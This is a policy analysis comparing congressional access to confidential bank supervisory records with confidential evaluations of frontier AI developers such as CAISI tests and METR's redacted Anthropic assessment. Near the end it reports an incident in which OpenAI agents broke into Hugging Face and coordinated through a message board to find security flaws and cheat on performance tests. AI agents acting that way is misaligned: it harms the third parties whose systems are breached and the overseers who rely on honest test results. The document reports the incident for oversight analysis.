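Two inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, also examined the affair. Treasury OIG's *OCC Needs to Strengthen Supervision of Trading Activities* (2014) attributes its audit to media attention and congressional hearings. The Senate report can't have prompted the audit, because the fieldwork ran from July 2012 to January 2013, before that report came out. Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board Should Enhance Its Supervisory Processes* (2014), which covers the Fed's own lessons from supervising the CIO, does refer to the Senate report. The Fed OIG marked its 77-page report as restricted.

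## How have other investigations handled bank supervisory records?

Congressional investigators have published confidential findings on several other banks, sometimes in more detail than the subcommittee did for JPMorgan. In most cases, the public already knew the bank was in trouble. Congress's auditors and the agencies' inspectors general also read supervisory records, but they usually publish their conclusions and keep the documents private.

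| Case | Who investigated | How they got the records | What they published | Was the bank still open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois, 1984–85 | House Banking Committee staff | Reviewed three regulators' files | Ratings, bad-loan figures and examiners' criticisms | Yes, with federal aid |
| Riggs Bank, 2004 | The subcommittee | Subpoenas and requests | Examiners' findings and the OCC's internal decisions | Yes, but about to be sold |
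| Washington Mutual, 2010–11 | The subcommittee | Subpoenas to the bank and two regulators | Examiners' memos, complete ratings and internal emails | No |
| HSBC, 2012 | The subcommittee | Subpoenas | The main criticisms in a supervisory letter | Yes |
| Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, 2023 | The Federal Reserve and the FDIC | Used their own files | Internal reviews and supervisory records | No |

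### Continental Illinois

Continental Illinois, a large Chicago bank, nearly collapsed in May 1984, when rumors about its condition led depositors to withdraw billions of dollars a week. On 26 July, the FDIC announced a permanent rescue, and Fernand St Germain, the chairman of the House Banking Committee, announced hearings the same day. His staff, with help from several congressional auditors, went through the examination files of the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC. They described this review in the committee's *Continental Illinois National Bank* (1985) and did not mention needing a subpoena.

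The staff published the OCC's ratings of Continental even though the bank was still open. The OCC had rated Continental's condition "good" and its management "excellent" six months before the failure of Penn Square, a small Oklahoma bank that had sold Continental many bad energy loans. The staff also published the total loans that examiners had classified as substandard or worse. These equaled 61% of Continental's capital in 1980, 67% in 1981 and 219% in 1983.

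Depositors acted on rumors while the examination reports were still confidential, so secrecy did not prevent the run on Continental. Publishing the reports earlier might not have helped much either. At the start of 1982, depositors would have read that the bank was well managed, and the figure for bad loans had barely moved. By the time the staff published their findings, regulators had promised that depositors and general creditors would lose nothing, so there was little reason for a new run.

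The staff concluded that banks should disclose more, because neither credit rating agencies nor securities analysts had understood the state of Continental's loans. They also found that examiners had softened their criticisms with compliments, and that the OCC had waited up to eight months before requiring the bank to respond. The examiners had looked mainly at very large loans and at those the bank had already identified as problems, which works badly when a bank doesn't know which of its loans are bad.

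### Riggs Bank

Riggs Bank, in Washington, held accounts for Augusto Pinochet, the former ruler of Chile, and for the government and ruling family of Equatorial Guinea. In 2003, Levin, the ranking minority member of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, asked it to investigate how well banks and regulators were applying new laws against money laundering. Staff from both parties carried out the inquiry, and the minority staff wrote the subcommittee's report, *Money Laundering and Foreign Corruption* (2004).

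The subcommittee issued "numerous subpoenas and document requests". Riggs received at least one subpoena and initially failed to identify some of the Equatorial Guinea accounts in its response. The staff also reviewed examination records and interviewed OCC officials, but they did not specify whether the OCC had received a subpoena when they described their methods.

Some of the most damaging evidence about the OCC concerned records that its examiner had tried to keep out of the files. Riggs had hidden Pinochet's accounts from examiners for two years and closed them only after an OCC examination in 2002. That July, the OCC's examiner-in-charge told his team not to put their examination memo or supporting papers in the agency's electronic files for the bank. About a month later, he accepted a job at Riggs. The OCC never issued a final report on the examination, so a committee that asked only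 for finished examination reports would have missed the episode.

The staff also found that the OCC had acted mainly after bad publicity. Its examiners had been finding serious weaknesses at Riggs since 1997, but it issued no enforcement order until 2003, after newspapers had linked some of the bank's accounts to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The staff recommended that regulators assess every bank's anti-money-laundering controls each year and publish the results. This recommendation went further than anything the subcommittee proposed after the London Whale affair. Publication would put pressure on careless banks and warn other banks about them, but it might also show criminals where controls were weak.

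Riggs's owners agreed to sell the bank the same week the report came out. The Independent described the sale as the end of the worst two months in the bank's history, which had included a record fine for money laundering offenses. The report probably didn't cause the sale, because the parties would have needed more than a few days to negotiate it. But the bank had known about the inquiry for much longer, which may have made its owners more willing to sell.

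Levin's success also depended on the subcommittee's willingness to use its powers for a minority member. James Leach, the senior Republican on the House Banking Committee, did not have that support in 1994, when Democrats controlled the House. He sued the Resolution Trust Corporation, the agency that dealt with failed savings banks, under the Freedom of Information Act. The docket of *Leach v. RTC* (1994), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, shows that he sued as ranking minority member, but the law he used was open to anyone. The court closed the case after about three months.

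### Washington Mutual and HSBC

The subcommittee subpoenaed regulators when it investigated Washington Mutual, a savings bank that failed in September 2008. Its final report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), lists subpoenas to the bank, the FDIC and the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a since-abolished agency that regulated savings banks. The documents the subcommittee obtained included examination reports. If it did not subpoena the OCC two years later, the reason was not doubt about its power to do so.

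The Washington Mutual inquiry was part of a wider investigation of the financial crisis. Bean (2016), who worked for the subcommittee for 15 years, called that investigation the longest and toughest of her time there. It took more than two years, covered over 50 million pages of documents and ended with a 750-page report.

The subcommittee promised to release nearly 500 pages of internal documents for its April 2010 hearing on bank regulators, according to its press release, *Senate Subcommittee Holds Second Hearing on Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. The exhibit list in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010) includes many of the memos in which examiners told the bank their findings, and the February 2008 letter lowering the bank's overall rating from 2 to 3. In the JPMorgan investigation, however, the subcommittee sealed the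 letter about JPMorgan's lowered rating and kept the rating out of its report.

One exhibit gives Washington Mutual's complete ratings two weeks before it failed, as "3/343432". The first digit is the overall grade, and the other six are the CAMELS grades in order. The bank received a 4, the second-worst grade, for its assets and its earnings, but a 3 overall. Someone who saw only the overall grade might have thought the bank was in moderate difficulty. The full set was more informative, but it still didn't indicate that the bank would fail within two weeks.

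The FDIC's files were useful because its staff had disagreed with the OTS. In January 2006, an OTS official wrote that the FDIC could not take part in examinations of banks with either of the two best ratings. That September, an FDIC employee suggested that the OTS must be afraid of what the FDIC might find. By August 2008, the two agencies were arguing about the bank's rating. The subcommittee collected records from both, so it could compare the account of the OTS, the responsible regulator, with that of the FDIC, which had wanted the OTS to be tougher.

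In a July 2008 email, an OTS official told Washington Mutual that the agency almost always required a written agreement from a bank with a 3 rating. The official added that anyone "looking over our shoulders" would probably be surprised that the bank didn't have one yet.

The 2012 HSBC inquiry involved a bank that was still open. The subcommittee issued subpoenas and reviewed more than 1.4 million documents on the bank's controls against money laundering. Levin's opening statement, *U.S. Vulnerabilities to Money Laundering, Drugs, and Terrorist Financing*, described a 31-page supervisory letter that the OCC sent in September 2010. The OCC had found that HSBC's American bank failed to monitor $60 trillion in wire transfers and account activity. Over three years, the bank also failed to carry out required checks on more than $15 billion in cash from its foreign affiliates.

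The supervisory letter was less than two years old. But the OCC had issued a public cease-and-desist order a month after sending it, so investors already knew that the bank's controls were deficient. Levin gave them a better idea of how serious the deficiencies were. Journalists using the records law have had much less success, as the long dispute over the HSBC monitor's report showed.

### Energy and commodities

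Soon after the London Whale hearing, the subcommittee sought another regulator's confidential file on JPMorgan. In July 2013, the bank had agreed to pay $410 million to settle accusations by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale electricity markets. FERC said the bank's traders had used 12 bidding strategies that led grid operators to overpay by tens of millions of dollars. It announced the settlement but did not release a 70-page document of its investigators' findings.

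The *New York Times* had already cited the document in its articles. American Banker's *JPMorgan FERC-Probe Records Sought by Senate Investigators* reports that Levin and McCain wrote to FERC on 2 August asking for it and other key records. These were enforcement records rather than a bank examiner's, but the senators wanted them for much the same reason. The public could learn from the settlement what JPMorgan had paid and which facts it accepted, but the findings would help the senators judge whether the penalty was adequate. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Edward Markey had sent FERC a separate letter in July, asking why it had not pursued the executives who planned the trades.

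That July, Levin told an interviewer that his subcommittee would use its subpoena power to examine banks' dealings in physical commodities. The subcommittee completed that broader inquiry in 2014, covering Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley, and published Federal Reserve records as part of it. None of the three companies was in danger of failing.

### Auditors and inspectors general

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, can read supervisory records and report its conclusions without publishing the records. In the mid-1970s, however, it had no legal authority to audit the OCC's or the Federal Reserve's supervision of banks, and it had long been in dispute over access to the FDIC's examination reports.

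Pressure on the regulators grew after several large banks failed and the public learned that the official lists of "problem banks" had lengthened. The *Washington Post* ran an article about a July 1974 examination report on Chase Manhattan, one of the banks that later became JPMorgan Chase. The head of the Federal Reserve responded publicly in January 1976 (Federal Reserve Board, *Chairman Arthur F. Burns statement regarding Washington Post article*, 1976). Chase survived the publicity, but it was a very large bank, as JPMorgan was in 2013.

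Several congressional committees asked the General Accounting Office (GAO) to study bank supervision. The first proposed terms would have let GAO's auditors take notes but not copies, and would have kept their report confidential unless the committee voted to release it. GAO objected to these terms in testimony in 1976. In April of that year the three regulators agreed to unlimited access, as GAO explained when it published the study in 1977. The auditors had good reason to insist on copies, because without them it would be hard to prove a finding that a regulator later disputed.

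Congress later gave GAO legal authority to examine the bank regulators, and GAO used its access again in 2023 after Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed. The chair and ranking member of the House Financial Services Committee requested a report, which GAO delivered on 28 April, within two months of the failures. The Congressional Research Service notes that GAO had access to confidential supervisory information for that work. A GAO review seems a good way to get an independent opinion quickly while protecting the records, but readers have to trust how the auditors select and interpret the evidence.

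Inspectors general also review bank failures that cost the deposit insurance fund a large amount of money. The law requires the inspector general of the bank's main regulator to explain the loss, recommend improvements and publish a version of the report without the confidential material. The public therefore gets some account of every such failure, but the requirement does not cover a case like the London Whale, where the bank lost its own money and stayed open.

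In that case, the Federal Reserve's inspector general decided what to release. In October 2014, the office published a four-page summary of its review and withheld the rest as "confidential" and "privileged". A spokesman would not say how many pages the full report had, according to ProPublica's *Secret Tapes Hint at Turmoil in New York Fed Team Monitoring JPMorgan*.

The full version is now in the Federal Reserve's public reading room, still marked as restricted. The summary had already disclosed that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervised JPMorgan for the Fed, had planned reviews of the CIO in 2008 and 2010 but never carried them out. It had also disclosed that the New York Fed hadn't told the OCC about the risks it had identified. The full version adds a chronology of the supervision from 2004 to 2012, separate assessments of two supervisory teams, and the officials' written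 objections with the inspector general's replies.

The Federal Reserve OIG blamed the missed reviews on competing demands, weak planning controls and a 2011 reorganization in which the JPMorgan team lost much of its knowledge of the CIO. It could not predict whether the reviews would have exposed the weaknesses behind the losses. It's hard to see why this part of the report needed protection in 2014. The reviews never took place, so the report had no findings from them to reveal, and the Senate had already published much more sensitive material about the same trades.

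ProPublica supplied some of the missing information from secret recordings. Carmen Segarra, a New York Fed examiner at Goldman Sachs, had recorded meetings in early 2012 in which a manager complained that the leaders of the team at JPMorgan were denying specialist examiners access to information and obstructing their inquiries. The recordings captured one manager's opinions, so they are weaker evidence than the team's own files would be. But outsiders had little other evidence, because the Senate had not investigated the New York Fed and the inspector general's summary named no one.

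A commission that Congress set up to investigate the financial crisis had disclosed more. In 2011 it published confidential reviews in which the Federal Reserve Board had repeatedly criticized the New York Fed's supervision. The commission had concentrated on Citigroup, which was still operating after receiving $476 billion in cash and guarantees from the government.

### When regulators publish their own records

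In April 2023, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC released internal reviews of their supervision of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank. They also chose to publish previously confidential supervisory information about the two banks. Both banks had failed in March, so the disclosures could not cause a run on them.

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that advises on government procedure, had made a similar distinction nearly three decades earlier. Its *Application and Modification of Exemption 8 of the Freedom of Information Act* (1995) favored secrecy for examination reports on open banks and disclosure for institutions that had stopped operating. The distinction is sensible, but a report on a failed bank can still contain information about its borrowers, and secrecy for every open bank would protect the regulators of a rescued bank like Continental from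 scrutiny.

A regulator that publishes its own records chooses which ones to release and has a reason to leave out the most embarrassing. The Congressional Research Service observes that outside evaluations may be more critical. Records on failed banks also reveal little about the risks at banks that are still open. For open banks, the Congressional Research Service suggests regularly publishing aggregate data, such as how many banks receive each CAMELS rating and how long Matters Requiring Attention stay unresolved. An annual report to Congress used to contain some of this information, but Congress repealed the reporting requirement in 1996.

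Totals would show whether examiners were finding more problems or letting them go uncorrected for longer, without identifying any bank. Members of Congress have also considered requiring regulators to give committees, in confidence, the names of poorly rated banks. That would let a committee ask about a bank before it failed, but a leaked list could do more harm than a leaked report on one bank.

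### The pattern and the exceptions

Committees have usually published supervisory records only after the public already knew of the problem. Depositors had already run on Continental, and Washington Mutual had already failed. Riggs, HSBC and JPMorgan were all under public enforcement orders when the subcommittee reported on them. Publication could still embarrass these banks and their regulators, but it was unlikely to give depositors their first reason to worry.

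This is partly because committees tend to open investigations after a public scandal. The cases therefore provide little evidence about what would happen if a committee revealed a serious problem known only to the bank and its regulator. They suggest, though, that committees are more willing to publish complete ratings and formal findings once a bank has failed. Continental is an exception, since House staff published its ratings while the bank was still open, but the government was already backing it by then.

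The 2014 commodities inquiry fits this pattern less well, because the subcommittee published Federal Reserve records on healthy companies that had suffered no comparable crisis. It was asking whether banks should be in commodities businesses at all, which is a question about the law as much as about any one bank's condition. The New York Fed review is also an exception, but in that case the inspector general withheld most of the review even though the trades had been public for more than two years.

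More recent demands in Congress raise a different problem because the records are largely about banks' customers. Members have sought FDIC records on banks' dealings with cryptocurrency companies and on customers whose accounts banks had closed. They have also sought the suspicious activity reports that banks filed on the accounts of Jeffrey Epstein, the late financier and convicted sex offender. For such records, it matters less whether the bank is still open or whether its problems are already public. A suspicious activity report can name people who have not been charged with a crime, and publishing it could harm them even if the bank had closed years before.

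## What confidential findings about frontier AI developers exist, and what protects them?

Governments and private evaluators hold a growing number of confidential findings about frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. No American statute protects these findings as broadly as bank law protects examination reports, and much of their secrecy depends on contracts. In the best-documented case, the company being examined decided which evidence its examiner could publish.

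| Holder | What it receives | Must companies take part? | What it publishes | What protects the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, in the US Commerce Department | Models to test, some of them unreleased | No | Some evaluation results | Agreements and general exemptions from records law |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models to test, some of them unreleased | No | Some evaluation results | Agreements and general exemptions from records law |
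| California's Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports, and summaries of risks from internal use of models | Yes | Anonymized annual reports, from 2027 | A specific exemption from state records law |
| New York's Department of Financial Services | Incident reports, from 2027 | Yes | Annual reports | The state's AI and records laws |
| European Commission | Technical documents, incident reports and access to models | Yes | No routine release of company files | Article 78 of the EU AI Act |
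| Private evaluators, such as METR | Internal data, interviews or early access to models | No | Their own assessments, sometimes redacted | Contracts with the companies |

### Government testers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the US government. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST, CAISI's agreements let the government evaluate models before and after their public release. Its arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024 and continue under updated memoranda of understanding, as a spokesperson confirmed in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

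By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. ExecutiveGov reported that developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards for national security tests. This lets testers see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. It also makes the results sensitive, because a detailed record of how such a model carried out a cyberattack could help an attacker.

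CAISI has far less authority over a developer than the OCC has over a bank. An OCC examiner can issue a Matter Requiring Attention, but CAISI has to persuade the company to make changes. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* quotes one of CAISI's stated aims as "driving voluntary product improvements".

The Freedom of Information Act applies to CAISI's files. Its Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from someone else, and a model's technical details would probably qualify. The exemption would protect CAISI's own conclusions only to the extent that they revealed what the company had supplied. Other exemptions cover classified information and agencies' internal deliberations. A separate federal law lets government laboratories withhold some results of joint research with companies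 for up to five years, but it is unclear whether CAISI's agreements are the kind that law covers.

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's technology department, does similar work and also depends on the companies' consent. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the *Financial Times* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and an opposition leader raised the report with the prime minister in the Commons. But that December, a minister said in a written parliamentary answer that the institute was still testing the world's most capable models before deployment (Reed and Elmore, 2026, *USA*).

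A House of Commons committee has questioned whether this should remain voluntary. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists, among possible questions for the four developers, whether companies should decide for themselves if a model needs independent testing.

British records law has no special exemption for AI evaluations, so the government would have to rely on the general exemptions for national security, commercial interests and information received in confidence. None of these stops officials from taking what they know to a new employer. Chi Onwurah, who chairs another Commons committee, raised a related worry about Matt Clifford, who was taking a senior role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. She asked the government what prevented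 him from sharing commercially valuable information, intentionally or otherwise.

### Reports that the law requires

California has the most specific secrecy rule, in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. The act requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The largest developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. These summaries matter because a company may use a powerful model for months before releasing it, or never release it.

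SB 53 exempts both kinds of report from the California Public Records Act, along with certain reports from employees. The office may show the summaries on internal use only to staff with a specific need to know. It may pass incident reports to the state legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. From January 2027 it must publish an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about incidents.

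The developers must also publish some documents, including their framework for managing catastrophic risks. They can redact these to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the removed text for five years. An investigator would therefore know that the text existed and who had it.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but takes effect only in January 2027, so its office holds no mandatory reports yet. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and has long experience of keeping examination records confidential. But New York's law on bank examination reports was written for financial companies, so it probably would not cover a report on an AI model just because the same department received it.

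Congress does not appear to have overridden either state law. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order can't repeal a state statute, so developers still have to comply unless Congress overrides the laws or a court blocks them.

The European Union has the strongest powers on paper. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, and the Act's timetable allowed it to start imposing fines in August 2026. Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to keep what they learn confidential. This protects trade secrets, source code and the effectiveness of inspections and audits, the last of which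 is close to the American reason for keeping bank examinations secret. The article also requires authorities to request only what they strictly need and delete it when they no longer need it, which protects the companies but could leave later investigators with less to examine.

### Private evaluators

Private organizations hold some of the most detailed findings. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies permanently, and cited the examiners who work inside banks as a precedent. The next month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. The company is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, a consulting firm. It said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some is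 commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors.

According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk team. Under the October terms, Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. METR may say whether it thinks a redaction is justified, so long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

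Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law scholar and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, rejected the comparison between AI evaluators and bank examiners. Examiners can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth or force out its managers, while evaluators can only investigate and report. In her view, if the company chooses the evaluators, controls what they see and is free to ignore them, the arrangement looks much like an internal compliance department. Her comments appeared in a CNBC story relayed by 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026). Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW has tested unreleased models for Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed that evaluators have no veto but thought they could still force a company to make an informed decision before a release.

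Hill is right about the powers, but her objection applies less to the value of the findings as evidence. The OCC had ample power over JPMorgan and still overlooked the London trades for months. An evaluator with no power to stop a model can still leave a useful record of what the company knew, if someone else can eventually read it.

That is far from guaranteed. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund their work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Banks also pay for their own supervision through fees to the OCC, but a bank can't cancel an examination by ending a contract.

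### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, shows how these arrangements can work. METR says it received training measurements, benchmark scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff, among other things (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

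Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times that pace. They also estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase.

Outsiders can check only part of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to the report, Anthropic explained that it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to share its main conclusions and to state whether they depended on redacted material. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss,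 but some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the confidential information.

The missing evidence makes the result less convincing. METR published its main calculation from benchmark scores, which put the rate of progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave answers from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of them fit the data about equally well. A skeptic could therefore read the public numbers as showing hardly any acceleration. METR had other reasons for its conclusion, but readers have to trust its judgment for some of them, and it admitted that they were relying on that judgment "much more than would be ideal".

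Anthropic's August risk report shows what a redacted version can leave out. According to Brinsa, the public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it sounded more certain than the private one.

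Small differences like this can matter because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

The redactions in November were much heavier than in METR's earlier reviews. In March, METR (2026) examined five redactions in an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models, and found that disclosing the passages would do the company some harm without telling the public much more about the risk. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, but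 Anthropic redacted nothing. How much a company will hide evidently depends less on its formal rights than on the subject, and data on how to speed up AI research may be the most valuable information a developer has.

The November terms also gave Anthropic wider redaction rights than it had announced three weeks earlier. This may be because the work had begun in August. Later assessments will show whether the company keeps to the narrower categories it announced.

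### Who could read the unredacted text?

Anthropic and the METR team that did the work had the evidence, but Anthropic refused to give it to a parliamentary committee. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November. He asked for either the complete report or a justification for each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic replied on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). It broadly accepted METR's conclusions but declined to provide the missing information. It conceded that withholding the information made METR's work harder to verify and called this a trade-off it was still assessing.

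Byrne (2026) answered the same day. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, he asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that the company could still show it privately to a committee.

Byrne seems to have the stronger argument. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is better than ordinary commercial secrecy, because if rapid AI progress is dangerous, helping every other developer speed up could harm the public as well as Anthropic. But that is a reason not to publish the evidence. A committee could read it in confidence without competitors seeing it, unless someone leaked or stole it.

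Theft is a serious risk, and every additional copy increases it. METR had two security incidents in the first half of 2026. In March, attackers stole a key that gave them paid access to public models. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it regarded both incidents as near misses and spent more on security afterwards (METR, 2026).

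Bank regulators face the same problem and have a partial answer. In July 2026 they said they would limit how they send and store highly sensitive supervisory information, partly by reading it on site (Sanneh, 2026, *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*). They also promised to tell a bank within 72 hours if its data was compromised. Anthropic could likewise let a few committee members or staff read the evidence at its offices without giving them a copy.

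### How does this compare with bank law?

Federal law has no equivalent of FOIA's Exemption 8 for AI, so a federal agency that tests AI would have to justify withholding its conclusions under exemptions written for other purposes. California's exemption is the closest American match, but it covers only particular reports to one state. Article 78 of the EU AI Act covers much more, though it works differently, by requiring authorities to keep information confidential.

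AI evaluations also have no established privilege. In a lawsuit, CAISI could claim the general privilege that protects agencies' deliberations before a decision. But CAISI doesn't decide whether a company may release a model, so a judge might ask which government decision its opinions were meant to inform. METR could not claim that privilege because it is a private body. If someone suing a developer subpoenaed METR's files, METR's contract with the developer would not by itself defeat the subpoena, although a judge could order everyone involved to keep the documents confidential.

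The rules differ most on what the company itself may disclose. A bank needs the OCC's permission to disclose examination findings, but no general law stops an AI developer from revealing what an evaluator has told it. In METR's case, the evaluator needed the developer's consent to publish.

Unlike a bank, an AI developer can warn customers, investors or other developers about a problem without waiting for a regulator's approval. But it can also advertise a favorable finding and stay quiet about a bad one, whereas a bank may not publish even a good CAMELS rating. METR negotiated the right to say when a redaction affected its conclusions. That right is a useful safeguard against selective disclosure, and it would be more reliable if the law guaranteed it.

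The period of secrecy may also need to be much shorter than the 25 years the OCC has proposed for bank records. A training method that gives one AI company an advantage may be common knowledge within a year or two, and the original reason for redacting it would then no longer apply. None of the arrangements described here is known to set a date for releasing redacted findings.

### Bills before Congress

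Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced models to join a federal testing program at the Energy Department and hand over code, training data and the models themselves on request. A company that deployed a model without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The bill will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

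Compulsory testing would give the government far more sensitive material than CAISI's agreements do. The exemption for commercial secrets would probably protect the code and the models, but the department's findings about them would be less protected unless Congress also wrote a specific exemption.

Anthropic is pressing for legislation too. Politico published a draft bill from the company in October 2026, and at the start of December Amodei set out five principles for an AI safety law. According to White, one of them is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems help build more capable successors. To enforce such a limit, a regulator would need to know how fast each company was progressing and how much of that progress came from AI. METR investigated both questions, and Anthropic has so far kept most of the best evidence on them private.

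## What would happen if Congress demanded findings about an AI developer?

A Senate committee could probably obtain most of an unpublished government evaluation of an AI model, though it might have to collect it from several places. The committee should publish less technical detail than the subcommittee published about JPMorgan's trades, because some details of the evaluation could help attackers for years. No committee seems to have publicly demanded such an evaluation yet, but senators came close in 2026.

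### What senators have asked for so far

The main requests followed an incident at OpenAI. On 21 July 2026 the company disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026), by Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, says the agents had set up a message board to coordinate their search for security flaws and for ways to cheat on performance tests. On 9 September Blumenthal asked OpenAI's chief executive for records. He was troubled by reports that the company had restricted an independent audit of the incident.

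Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened his own investigation the same week. He gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and said the company had been reckless to continue testing after detecting the behavior (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). He wanted detailed internal communications as well as technical information. He complained that the outside auditors "had limited visibility" into the attack and its aftermath (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

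Both senators asked for the company's own records in letters, which have no legal force. Hawley had sent a similar letter to Meta in August 2025, asking for its internal rules on chatbots after Reuters reported that the rules allowed romantic conversations with children.

Senators have put less pressure on the government's testers. In October 2026 Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the White House to give CAISI enough money and expertise to keep up with new models. (CAISI is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.) In their letter, described in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, they argued for more independent testing but did not press for past test results. In July Senator Elizabeth Warren went further on military uses, asking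 the Department of War and technology companies to turn over AI contracts, according to Morrison Foerster's *Congressional Investigations Quarterly* (2026).

### What the next Congress may want

Democrats take control of both houses on 3 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026) predicts subpoenas early in the year, once committees have adopted their rules, and notes that incoming chairs can send letters before then.

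WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) expects lawmakers to ask which models CAISI is evaluating, how its mission has changed, and whether leadership and staff changes have weakened its independence. It also expects them to ask developers how they test models before release and monitor them afterwards. A second WilmerHale alert, *After the Election* (2026), warns companies that several House and Senate committees may investigate the same issue at once. Law firms sell advice on these investigations, so they have a reason to stress the danger, but the senators' own letters support the firm's predictions.

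Lawmakers also have a new reason to ask about CAISI's independence. Officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story published by PBS News, *AP sources* (2026). CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, faces a much larger investigation. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House, has promised to examine the conduct of the department and the chip company Nvidia, according to a statement included in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). A department under that much pressure may fight every request, including a reasonable one for a test report.

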